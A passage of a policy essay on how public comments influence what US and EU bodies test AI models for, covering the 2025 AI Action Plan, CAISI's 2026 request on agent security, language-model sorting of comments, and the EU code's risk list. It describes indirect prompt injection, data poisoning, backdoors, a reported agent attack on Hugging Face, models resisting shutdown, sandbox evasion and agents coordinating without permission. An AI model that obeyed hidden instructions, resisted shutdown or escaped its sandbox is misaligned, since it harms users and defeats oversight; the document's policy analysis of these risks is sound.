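The White House released the plan on 23 July 2025. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the copy in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, puts CAISI in charge of testing frontier models for national security risks, together with the models' developers and agencies with expertise in cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI should also examine rival countries' models for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors, and check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The plan also calls for research on measurement, guidelines to help agencies run their own evaluations, and meetings at least twice a year to share methods.

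These sections come closest to what Anthropic and the security-minded groups requested. Anthropic got a national testing program inside the Commerce Department, though testing remained a voluntary partnership with developers. ARI got evaluations of foreign models. The investment firm True Ventures had proposed a center for sharing information on AI security threats, and the plan includes one.

The plan did little or nothing about other requests. It has no moratorium on dangerous systems and no general requirement for bias audits. The IAPP found that the plan also left out copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails on high-risk uses, three of the organizations' most common priorities. The administration made "woke AI" a priority, although few commenters had. The plan kept NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies, as many organizations had wanted, but ordered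 NIST to delete its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

### Why a match doesn't prove influence

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan. IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from the submissions, about 46 for each one in the plan. With that many, a large number would almost inevitably match the plan even if officials had read none of them.

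A match is better evidence when the government was unlikely to have done the same thing anyway. Let *i* be the chance, judged before seeing the plan, that a submission persuaded officials to adopt an idea, and *q* the chance that the idea would have appeared without it. If a persuaded official always includes the idea, then after a match:

chance of influence = *i* / (*i* + (1 − *i*) × *q*)

Suppose *i* is 50 percent. Testing for cyberattack skills was already government policy, so *q* might be 80 percent, and a match would raise the chance of influence only to 56 percent. For a strange proposal with a *q* of 5 percent, a match would raise it to 95 percent. Officials could have thought of the center for sharing threat information themselves, even though it looks distinctive, because banks and power companies have had similar centers for decades.

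The timing doesn't settle the matter either. The Commerce Department gave CAISI much the same testing duties when it renamed the center in June, a month before the plan came out. The March submissions could have influenced that decision, or the department could have been continuing work the center already did. Companies also had other ways to reach officials, as the banks did while regulators were writing the Volcker Rule. Because commenters knew what the administration wanted, some probably chose requests it was already likely to grant.

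Researchers can look for the influence of public comments on financial rules by comparing drafts with final texts and reading the regulators' replies. The White House published neither a draft of the plan nor replies to the submissions, and it required commenters to agree that the government could reuse their words "without attribution". With little extra work, an evaluator could make influence easier to trace by publishing its provisional testing agenda before asking for comments, and then giving the source of each change.

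### How a language model reads the comments

A few people can't quickly compare thousands of documents, so researchers increasingly use software for the first reading. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies and described their processing methods in detail.

They first grouped near copies with MinHash, which estimates how much wording two texts share. Typically, software splits each letter into short runs of words, then divides the number of runs found in both letters by the number of distinct runs across the two. If two letters have 100 runs each and share 90, the overlap is 90/110, or 82 percent. A language model then read representative letters from each group and listed their specific claims, 13.6 million in all.

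To find claims on the same subject as a part of a rule or an agency's reply, the software converted each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. It retrieved the closest candidates, a second model scored each pair, and a larger language model made the final decision on pairs that scored above a low cutoff. IFP's project also had two main steps, extracting recommendations and clustering those that called for similar actions.

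In the DOCKET project, only about 71 percent of comments were usable, because some records were unreachable and software could not read some PDF files. For NIST, CAISI's parent agency, the figure was 43 percent. The model that scored matches reached 0.69 overall, on a scale where 1 means finding every true match and no false ones, but it scored below 0.1 for six agencies, each of which had 25 or fewer true matches to test it on. An AI evaluator's first consultation would probably have few examples too.

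### What automated sorting can lose

Language models are good at telling whether a comment supports or opposes a proposal, but much worse at identifying its main argument. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,260 comments about a proposal on which foods shops must stock to accept federal food benefits. The models judged support or opposition correctly for 91 to 96 percent of a sample of 150 comments that the researchers had labeled. Even with 17 categories written by experts, they identified the main argument correctly only 41 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the model.

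Without the experts' categories, all four models agreed on the main argument in only 1.4 percent of comments. One convenience-store worker feared that a minimum-stock rule would leave the shop with spoiled food. One model labeled this "small store burden", another "inventory waste", and two "small business impact". All of these labels are reasonable, but an official counting the people worried about waste would get different answers from different models. The experts' categories raised full agreement to about 30 percent. Najera and colleagues argue that this hid the disagreement instead of resolving it, because each model had to fit complicated comments into the same few categories.

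The study covered one food rule. The researchers had no labels from a second team to show how often people would disagree with each other, so some of the disagreement may be normal. But the disagreement matters more for a testing agenda than for most rules. An evaluator asking which risks to test for has no proposal for people to support or oppose, so it depends on the part of the analysis that models do worst.

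Rare points are especially easy to lose. If one engineer reports that AI agents obey instructions hidden in calendar invitations, a model may file this under "cybersecurity" with hundreds of general requests for better security, and readers of the summary will learn only that many people care about cybersecurity. A fixed list of categories also has no place for a danger that nobody had thought of when experts wrote it.

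The categories also leave out tone. Carvão and colleagues found no valid second outlook for 463 submissions. Many of these writers called AI theft and wanted development to stop, and some feared for their jobs. Carvão and colleagues had to describe this anger in words. An official who saw only the label "Public Interest AI" would not know whether the writer wanted wider access to AI or none at all.

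A model's own views could also affect its summaries, although nobody seems to have measured this well. Spangher and colleagues asked models to write their own criticisms of proposed rules, and only 18 to 30 percent of the models' points matched those people had made. Most of the models agreed more with government and industry than with labor unions. This is a good reason not to ask a model what the public would probably say, but it doesn't show that a model leans the same way when it summarizes real comments.

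### Checking the software's work

Researchers often check a model's results by comparing them with another model's. In the Harvard project, two models agreed on the type of sender about 99 percent of the time and on outlook about 85 percent of the time. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two models can make the same mistake. Carvão and colleagues also corrected some results by hand, such as an engineer's personal comment that the software had attributed to Microsoft.

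People can check a random sample of the software's output instead. Annotators checked 50 results from each of eleven steps in the DOCKET project and found 95 percent of them correct. Such checks find wrong labels but may miss claims the software never extracted. To test for missed claims, the researchers used about 1,200 links between comments and replies that an earlier study had found in the FCC's net neutrality case, and their software recovered 88 percent.

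Random samples are also poor at finding rare points. If five of the 721 organizations mention an unusual danger, and a checker reads 50 submissions chosen at random, the chance of missing all five is

(671/721)⁵ ≈ 70 percent.

Najera and colleagues suggest sending people the comments that several models classify differently. This should direct attention to complicated comments, but people still wouldn't read a strange report that every model classifies as "cybersecurity".

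The organizations that submitted comments could catch many omissions. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that promotes open-source software, found that IFP's database had reduced its joint comment with the Apereo Foundation to three recommendations. An agency could send each organization the points extracted from its comment and ask what was missing.

Most AI consultations are small enough for staff to read everything. One person could read all the Action Plan submissions in about six and a half weeks, spending 15 minutes on each of the 721 organizations and 30 seconds on each individual. If staff read everything, software would be most useful for finding related comments and checking for anything they missed.

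### Agency use and the legal doubts

At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyze comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. Lee (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether a commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments into categories and detect their sentiment. Models do best at judging a commenter's position. Sorting by category is riskier because a bad category can hide an argument from the staff who have to answer it.

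The administration may want software to do much more. The advocacy group Public Citizen described a tool called SweetREX, still in development in August 2025, that could pick out regulations to eliminate, analyze hundreds of thousands of comments, and draft the final rule. Agencies would decide how closely people supervised it.

Former federal officials told Lee that courts might overturn rules made with AI. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to make reasoned decisions, but Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI center at the University of Florida, said it is generally impossible to understand how current AI systems reach their conclusions. If a model misclassified a chemist's objection, the agency might be unable to explain why.

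A post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, compares AI tools that process public comments to the contractors who already summarize comments for agencies. On this view, AI mainly changes the speed and scale of the delegation. Judges can't see how a contractor reasoned either, and they usually review the reasons the agency gives. The comparison is limited because an agency can question a contractor about a strange decision, and a single faulty model could make the same mistake across a whole docket.

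Legal writers disagree about how much agencies should disclose. Another post on Notice & Comment argues that agencies and courts need to know at least how a model was trained, but that federal purchasing rules make this information hard to get. Ascher, a lawyer writing on the same blog, doubts that every use of AI triggers a duty to disclose, and suggests that commenters ask about it because the agency would probably then owe them a reasoned answer. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes that agencies publish the weight their software gives to each kind of comment, and count form letters as a sign of public concern but not as separate technical evidence.

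When an agency proposes a rule, it must answer important objections, even if a person or a program loses the comment. The Action Plan was not a proposed rule, so a security engineer whose submission was lost in the wrong category would be owed no reply and would have no rule to challenge.

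## The US evaluation center's 2026 request on AI agent security

The White House request covered all of AI policy and came from offices that don't test models themselves. In January 2026 CAISI, which does test models, asked for advice on the security of AI agents, one of the subjects it works on, and said the answers might inform its evaluations. Of the American consultations described so far, this one came closest to asking the public what a government should test, though CAISI didn't ask in those words.

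### What CAISI asked and what it ruled out

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 8 January and allowed 60 days for replies. It contained 24 questions in five groups. The first group was about threats that affect AI agents but not ordinary software. The second was about which defenses work and how mature they are, and the third was about how to assess the security of a particular agent. The fourth covered ways to restrict, change and monitor the environments where agents act. The fifth covered other topics, including research priorities and other countries' approaches.

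CAISI named several risks. Attackers can corrupt a model through the data it reads during training (data poisoning) or while it works. In indirect prompt injection, which happens while the model works, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent obeys them. A builder can also plant a backdoor. Even a model that nobody has tampered with may do damage, for example by exploiting a loophole in its instructions or pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

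CAISI also didn't want comments on the security of generative AI in general, on chatbots that can't act on their own, or on people using agents to carry out cyberattacks. It left out that last subject because NIST was already drafting a separate guideline on misuse. Yet five months after the request, cyber capabilities became the focus of the government's pre-release testing under Executive Order 14409.

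The request particularly sought input from agent developers, organizations that deploy agents, and computer security researchers. This fits NIST's legal functions, which include helping industry improve the quality of its products. It also fits the questions, most of which required experience building, running or attacking an agent. The answers could improve CAISI's estimates of how likely a danger is and how well a test would detect it. They would add little about how much the harm matters to people, because none of the questions concerned that.

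CAISI marked nine questions as priorities for people with little time. It left two notable questions off that list: the one on where research should focus, which came closest to asking for a testing agenda, and the one on dangers specific to systems of several agents. The July attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents, made the second question urgent.

CAISI accepted comments only through Regulations.gov and said it would post the relevant ones without redaction. Someone who had found an unpatched flaw in a widely used agent would have had to either reveal it to attackers or leave out the details that made the report useful. An employee worried about a developer's internal tests faced a similar choice. An evaluator that wants such reports needs a confidential channel as well as a public one.

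The formal notice said only that responses "may inform" CAISI's evaluations. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, released four days later, stated more firmly that the input "will" contribute to them. Neither wording required CAISI to reply to anyone who responded.

### Who answered

More than 930 organizations and individuals submitted comments by the deadline, according to a docket count reported by the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. The docket numbers on posted comments run only a little past 500, and the security company Zenity counted just over 500 when it downloaded the submissions. The numbers probably differ because the docket website counts everything that arrives, while agencies often don't post duplicates or irrelevant submissions. If so, CAISI received about 930 comments, and the public can read a little over 500 of them.

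*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), from the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, counted more than 80 substantive comments, about 9 percent of the 930. Zenity called all 500 or so "detailed", so the two reviews evidently had different standards.

Wallsten and Oh Lam list 71 organizations by name. Sorted by type, the list gives a rough idea of who took part:

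| Type of organization | Number |
|---|---|
| Companies | 40 |
| Trade associations and similar industry bodies | 12 |
| Think tanks, policy groups and other nonprofits | 6 |
| Other coalitions and standards groups | 5 |
| Universities and research laboratories | 4 |
| Small projects that are hard to classify | 3 |
| Government agencies | 1 |

Companies and trade associations make up 52 of the 71 filers on the list, or 73 percent. The one government agency is the California Privacy Protection Agency. The list has no labor union, consumer group or civil rights organization. Wallsten and Oh Lam chose filings that they thought would interest people who follow technology policy, so the list isn't a random sample. They left out the filing from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The list also includes no individuals, who probably sent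 many of the other comments.

Some companies also took part more than once. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each sent their own comments, and all five are members of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by the frontier developers, which submitted *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). Judge-Lord's objection to counting letters at the EPA applies here too, since ten filings that agree may represent far fewer than ten independent opinions.

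### What the filings agreed on

Most filers wanted NIST to extend its existing security guidance to agents instead of starting a new set. Wallsten and Oh Lam call this the most common position and list Amazon, Microsoft and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology among its supporters. They also found a consensus that indirect prompt injection is the top threat and that developers can't rely on a model's own training to stop it. Some filers cited attacks that adapted to such defenses and got past them more than 90 percent of the time, and wanted at least one fixed check outside the model, such as software that blocks any payment above a set amount.

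That advice matters for testing. If determined attackers nearly always get past the model's own defenses, testing the model alone will keep producing the same result. An evaluator would learn more by attacking the whole system and recording whether the outside check stops the attacks.

The consensus is weak evidence of what the filers would have raised unprompted, though, because CAISI had used prompt injection as its first example of a risk. Its staff had also published work on testing agents for this kind of hijacking a year earlier. Companies that run agents do see these attacks, so the danger is real, but CAISI didn't need a public request to learn of it.

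Other recommendations matched the business of whoever made them. A large group of companies, including Okta, which sells identity software, wanted every agent to have a digital identity that others can verify. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed a naming system that ties agents to domains. These companies know the subject well, but they would also profit from the solution, much like the banks that explained trading to the regulators who wrote the Volcker Rule. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that every competitor will have to build around whichever design NIST picks.

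Trade associations asked for guidance that was voluntary and flexible. TechNet, a technology industry group, praised aviation regulators for setting required outcomes instead of dictating designs. NIST can't impose mandates on the industry, but Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that voluntary standards rarely stay voluntary in practice. A court may use a NIST standard to judge whether a company was negligent, and insurers and government buyers may require companies to follow it. Only one filer, the app makers' trade group ACT, warned directly that guidance written with giant companies in mind could shut out small developers.

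A few filings dealt with testing. Google wanted benchmarks designed for agents. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, proposed a public database of AI vulnerabilities like the one for ordinary software. Princeton researchers asked for standard tests of reliability, arguing that agents in critical infrastructure would need to work 99.9 to 99.999 percent of the time.

The Princeton request shows how a good suggestion can be expensive to carry out. Suppose an agent fails on a fraction *f* of its runs. The chance that it gets through *n* independent runs without failing is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below *f*, a tester needs enough clean runs to bring that chance down to 5 percent, which works out at roughly

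*n* ≈ 3 / *f*

For 99.9 percent reliability, *f* is 0.001 and the tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. For 99.999 percent, the number rises to about 300,000. A tester could automate that many runs of a task that takes seconds, but hardly of one that takes an agent several hours.

Zenity, which sells security products for agents, reviewed the same comments and reported somewhat different results. It loaded them into NotebookLM, a Google AI tool that answers questions about documents, and listed four threats that "everyone agrees on". One was that a hijacked agent could spread malicious instructions to other agents, which is not among Wallsten and Oh Lam's ten main findings. Zenity has a commercial reason to stress how such attacks spread, but the difference may also come from the software or from how each reviewer framed the search. As with the Action Plan, an official would have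 seen different priorities depending on which summary they read.

### Harms that are not security breaches

Security specialists usually define their job as keeping information secret, correct and accessible (confidentiality, integrity and availability). CAISI's request covered the behavior of untampered models only where it threatened one of these properties. The Frontier Model Forum was comfortable with that approach and thanked CAISI for developing voluntary guidelines. Anthropic (2026) largely stayed within that scope, discussing prompt injection, attacks on an agent's memory, third-party tools and the user's ability to oversee the agent.

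The Box Commons, a small group, rejected the request's framing as "dangerously incomplete" in its *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026). It argued that a technically secure agent can still cause catastrophic harm through its behavior, and wanted NIST to treat behavioral safety as a separate field. It cited federal court rulings, state laws and insurers that have begun to exclude AI from their policies.

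The criticism is partly unfair, because CAISI listed misaligned objectives among its risks. But it is right about harms that involve no breach. A company could set up a sales agent that wears down confused elderly customers until they buy something. The agent would have permission to contact the customers and take their money, and all the data would stay secure, so it could get a perfect score on a security evaluation. The evidence from insurers is less convincing, because they also exclude risks they merely find hard to price.

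The Future of Life Institute kept to CAISI's priority questions but raised a different concern, that checks on individual components miss harms that arise when agents interact. For example, one agent may have permission to read customer records and another to send emails. Each passes its own test, but together they can send the records to a stranger. The institute also cited experiments in which models resisted shutdown.

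Both filings concern what an evaluator should test, but the institute's would be easier for CAISI to use. Tests of several agents working together would still fall under security, so they could fit into CAISI's existing program. The Box Commons asked for a wider program, which CAISI's technical staff probably couldn't adopt without a decision from higher up.

### CAISI's published summary

CAISI published a report on the responses, NIST AI 800-5, in May 2026, about ten weeks after the deadline. The White House science office had never published such a report on the Action Plan submissions. Peter Cihon, one of the CAISI report's five writers, was the official named in the request as the contact for questions.

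In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) sorted the input into threats to agents, ways of reducing and assessing those threats, and help the government could offer. They found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. According to their abstract, commenters saw several roles for government, including writing implementation guidance, helping organizations share information, and promoting standards.

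Two of these areas of agreement repeat points from CAISI's request, in which it said that security problems could hold back adoption and asked which threats were unique to agents. People who thought agents posed no special problem had little reason to comment. The third area of agreement is more informative because CAISI asked an open question about whether existing cybersecurity practices suit agents, and commenters could have called those practices adequate or useless.

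The abstract attributes ideas to commenters as a group. It lists what they wanted from government without committing CAISI to any of it, and it does not mention adding, dropping or reordering tests. A commenter would learn from it that others shared a concern, but not whether that concern had affected CAISI's evaluations.

### Looking for a comment's influence

The most promising trace of public input is in a guideline on incidents. Federal law defines a cybersecurity incident largely in terms of someone acting "without lawful authority" or breaking security rules. Anthropic and Microsoft told CAISI that existing federal definitions don't fit an agent that has permission to use a system and then causes harm with it.

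In October 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a guideline from NIST, NSA and CISA (the federal agency for cybersecurity and critical infrastructure), introduced a new term for such cases. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise their operator's limits or human oversight. "SI" stands for "super intelligence" and appears where NIST used to write "AI". An agent that makes an unauthorized payment could cause such an incident without breaking into anything. An agent hijacked through prompt injection would not, because the agencies count the attacker's commands as instructions.

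The close match with the two companies' comments has other possible explanations. The Action Plan had already assigned NIST work on AI incidents. In May, more than 400 people discussed the subject at a workshop, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updates to the agency's incident guidelines among the future work that came out of it. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. One of the October practices, limiting agents to intended channels of communication so that they can't coordinate without permission, seems to be a response to that attack.

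The match is only weak evidence that the filings influenced NIST. If there was an even chance beforehand that the filings would persuade NIST, and a 90 percent chance that it would have written a similar definition anyway, then by the formula used for the Action Plan, the match raises the chance of influence from 50 to about 53 percent.

Shared wording is another clue to influence, as it was in Carpenter and colleagues' study of financial rules. The October guideline shares long phrases with CAISI's own request. Both define an agent in almost identical terms, including "scaffolding software" that equips a model with tools "to take a range of discretionary actions". Officials kept their own definition through the consultation, which is reasonable because nobody disputed it. This doesn't rule out influence on the practices themselves. In the introduction, the agencies credit existing NIST publications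 on cybersecurity.

In November, NIST also released a draft revision of its catalog of attacks on machine learning, with a new focus on agents. This is the subject the filers agreed on most. But when NIST (2026) announced the draft, it credited a review of published research, conversations with experts and its own staff's work, and didn't mention the request. The public can comment on the draft until 18 December.

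The comments' effect on the tests themselves is even harder to trace, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research and a comment could change a test without anyone outside knowing. CAISI's management also changed around April, between the comment deadline and the published summary. According to a report relayed by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited the White House's science and cyber directors to help run the center. As a result, the people who read the comments may no longer choose the tests.

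CAISI could have shown how it used the comments with little effort. A guideline could list the relevant comments under each practice, as the EPA does in its replies, and a summary could state which suggestions the center had adopted, rejected or not yet decided on.

### The two drafts on misuse

CAISI's request left out the misuse of AI models by people. NIST AI 800-1 advises developers on preventing it, and that guideline's development is easier to trace because NIST published a first draft in July 2024, took comments, and published a second in January 2025.

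When NIST released the first draft, it had already named biological weapons, cyberattacks and sexual images made without consent as examples of misuse. The second draft added detailed appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks, so the revision mainly expanded on dangers the government had already chosen. NIST credited public comments with helping to shape the second draft, but its staff were also working on biology and cyber tests at the time, so the comments may not have been the main reason for those additions.

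The second draft also gave more detail on evaluations, paid more attention to companies that build on someone else's model, and put more emphasis on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could do without it. In a hypothetical test, if 14 of 100 beginners completed a step toward a weapon with a model's help and 10 of 100 completed it with only a search engine, the model would account for about four of the 14 successes. Developers of openly released models had long argued for this comparison, which tends to favor them when the same information is easy to find elsewhere.

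This comment process was slow. CAISI's January 2026 request, published a year after the second draft, still cited it as a draft.

### Pressure for mandatory tests

Senators can influence what the government tests more directly than people who comment on a docket. In October 2026, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the administration about AI testing. CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reported that they wanted agencies to test models more rigorously for security threats and for sandbox evasion, in which a model gets out of the closed environment where its developers or testers run it. They also called for mandatory federal standards and independent testing. Their letter addresses both questions that CAISI's request separated, how dangerous models are and how much the government should care.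 The senators have no special knowledge of how often models escape, but voters elected them to judge the second question.

If Congress gave an agency power to set binding rules on testing, the agency would normally have to publish proposed rules for public comment. That duty would cover the requirements for developers, but courts could still treat an evaluator's own choice of tests as a budget decision exempt from it. Classified tests could also fall under the exemption for military and foreign affairs. A law meant to give the public a say in what the government tests for would need to require that consultation explicitly.

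## How the EU chose the risks AI developers must assess

The European Union has already asked outsiders which AI risks belong on an official list. Its AI Act requires companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it defines those risks only in general terms. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, and about 1,000 people could comment during the process. All three drafts and the final version contain a list of risks, so anyone can see what the drafters added, dropped or weakened.

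The code tells developers which risks to assess, and they run the tests themselves or pay others to do it. The AI Office, the EU's own evaluator, can test for other risks. But the Office will judge companies that sign the code by how well they follow it, so a risk missing from the code's list may get little attention from either the developers or the Office.

### How the drafting worked

The AI Office called for participants and written views at the end of July 2024 and received 427 submissions. Around 1,000 people attended the first general meeting on 30 September. Individual experts and academics made up more than two-thirds of attendees, industry 21 percent and model developers 4 percent, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

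The Office chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and their independence, including having no financial interests at stake. They led four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the others with assessing systemic risks, reducing them by technical means, and managing them inside companies. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who also chairs the international report on AI safety, led the group on reducing risks by technical means.

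For each draft, the chairs published the text, participants filled in a survey, the working groups met, and the chairs revised the draft. Participants rated and commented on each measure in the first draft through the European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024). They had about two weeks and sent in 354 submissions. They had four weeks for the second draft, over Christmas and New Year, and less than three for the third.

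*Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and another group, LobbyControl, describes tightly controlled meetings. Participants sent in questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could react to speakers with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. Voting is a quick way to find out what concerns most of the room, but a question about a danger that only two specialists have noticed will rarely reach the top ten.

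Companies that build the models also had their own workshops with the chairs. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those invited. Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received the promised minutes. The European Commission's announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), partly confirms the imbalance. It offered workshops to developers and national governments in March 2025, when the chairs were still only planning some for civil society groups and for companies that build on the models. In the end civil society got one workshop, according to Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19, and the organizers said there that only minor changes were still possible.

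The AI Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society, as Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators. He saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, in which civil society got a place in the process and developers got direct access to the drafters.

### From six mandatory risks to four

The main change to the list concerned large-scale discrimination, for example when many employers use the same biased model to screen job applicants. Assessing this risk was mandatory in the first two drafts and optional in the third, and the final requirement was somewhere in between.

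| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Status of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Mandatory |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Mandatory, but more narrowly defined |
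| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Optional |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | Developers must consider it but may rule it out |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) also asked participants what makes a risk systemic and which risks to add first. CAISI did not ask this as plainly in its request on AI agents.

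Some participants wanted the drafters to do more about discrimination. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked them to broaden the category and drop the condition that the discrimination be "large-scale" (CDT 2024). It also asked them to weigh the probability and severity of each risk openly. It seems to have thought that the drafters were tacitly letting the enormous scale of some theoretical catastrophes make up for a low or unknown probability. Companies were also divided. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, warned in its comments, *EU AI Act* (2024), that risks with better recent evidence would get too few resources.

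The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) kept discrimination on the mandatory list but limited it to illegal discrimination that comes from a model's own tendencies, leaving out deliberate misuse. The draft merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight. It also added a second tier of "additional risks for consideration", including privacy violations, major accidents and sexual images of children.

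The first draft already had a hierarchy of risks, though critics attacked the second tier as a new one. Under the first draft, developers "may" identify further risks such as mass surveillance, while in the second they promised to consider them, which is slightly stronger. Some accounts also get the date wrong for when discrimination became optional. It was still one of the five mandatory risks in the second draft, but Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre brief, imply that it became optional in that draft.

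In the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, dated 11 March 2025, the drafters moved large-scale illegal discrimination to an appendix of optional risks, along with privacy and other fundamental rights. Developers had to consider these risks only where they were reasonably foreseeable, and had to select them for full assessment only if they were specific to the most advanced capabilities.

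### Why accounts of the final list differ

Some accounts of the final code say the drafters dropped the two-tier list, while others say the code still singles out four risks. Both are partly right because they describe different steps in the same procedure.

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published on 10 July 2025, sets out two ways for a risk to get onto a developer's list. Under the first, every signatory must treat the four risks in the last row of the table as systemic, whatever it thinks of its own model.

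The second is a procedure with three steps. The developer first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on a long list of examples, which includes discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment and democratic processes. It then analyzes the nature and sources of each risk, and finally decides which ones are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

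The final version puts four risks on every developer's list automatically, and other risks are added only if they pass a filter. Developers must analyze every risk on their list, and the separate heading for optional risks has been removed. Torchio and Goodger write that the final version does not distinguish between systemic risks, but this is true only of risks already on the list.

Suppose a developer's new model marks down job applications from women. The developer must list discrimination as a possible risk, which the third draft did not clearly require. The developer then considers whether the problem is specific to the most advanced capabilities. If a much weaker model from three years earlier did the same, the developer can argue that it isn't and stop the assessment there. That argument is much harder to make if the bias gets worse as models improve.

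The code asks for thorough model evaluations when a developer analyzes the risks it has already identified. To identify those risks, the developer can rely on published research, past incidents and what it knows about similar models. It could therefore rule out discrimination without rigorously testing for it, and may not find out whether its model poses that risk. It cannot rule out weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or loss of control this way.

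According to Torchio and Goodger, developers have to record in reports to the AI Office how they reached their decision, and publish summaries. An official who thinks a company ruled out discrimination too easily can at least see its reasons and object.

### The drafters' reasons and their critics

The drafters base their main argument on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to things such as health, security or fundamental rights.

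On this reading, harm to fundamental rights is one way for a risk to be serious enough, but the risk must still come from frontier capabilities. A model that can design a pathogen is dangerous because it is highly capable, but even a crude model can discriminate against people. The chairs repeated this view in a statement on the final text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They called the link to the most advanced capabilities the core of the definition and mentioned "challenging legal constraints" on their work.

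CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued in response that the drafters had added a condition the lawmakers did not intend. A model has to pass a threshold before the systemic-risk rules apply to it, and under the drafters' reading, each risk then has to pass another. The Act's recitals, explanatory passages that help courts interpret a law, mention harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models and describe systemic risks as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A biased model used by millions of people could therefore be a systemic problem even if its bias is not new.

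The words "specific to" in the definition support the drafters. But the recital would make little sense if discrimination could never qualify. The final code therefore fits the law better than the third draft did, because it leaves the question open for each model. CDT also disputed the factual claim that discrimination is unrelated to capability, citing research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

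CDT's argument based on the international report on AI safety is weaker. That report lists privacy and environmental harm as systemic risks, but it doesn't use "systemic" in the Act's sense.

The legal argument also can't fully explain the change. The second draft used the same link to high-impact capabilities as a criterion for choosing risks, but still had discrimination on the mandatory list. The Act did not change between December and March. The drafters had warned that they were short of time and would probably make significant changes later, so they may have considered the definition more carefully. Comments from developers may also have persuaded them to apply it more strictly.

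The drafters' other reason, given in the third draft, was that fundamental rights were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including those on data protection and online platforms. For example, another part of the Act regulates a company that turns a general model into a hiring tool. That company, called a downstream provider, knows who will use the tool and for what, which the model's developer often doesn't. In the second draft, the drafters had also chosen risks partly by whether a developer could assess them at its own level.

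CDT examined each of the other laws. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many model developers do not run one. The Digital Markets Act requires no assessment of fundamental rights. The AI Act's rules for high-risk products cover hiring tools, but a tool's maker must address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design. If the bias is in the underlying model, the maker may be unable to remove it. The model's developer could, but the third draft gave it little reason to look for bias and required it to share only limited information about its training data.

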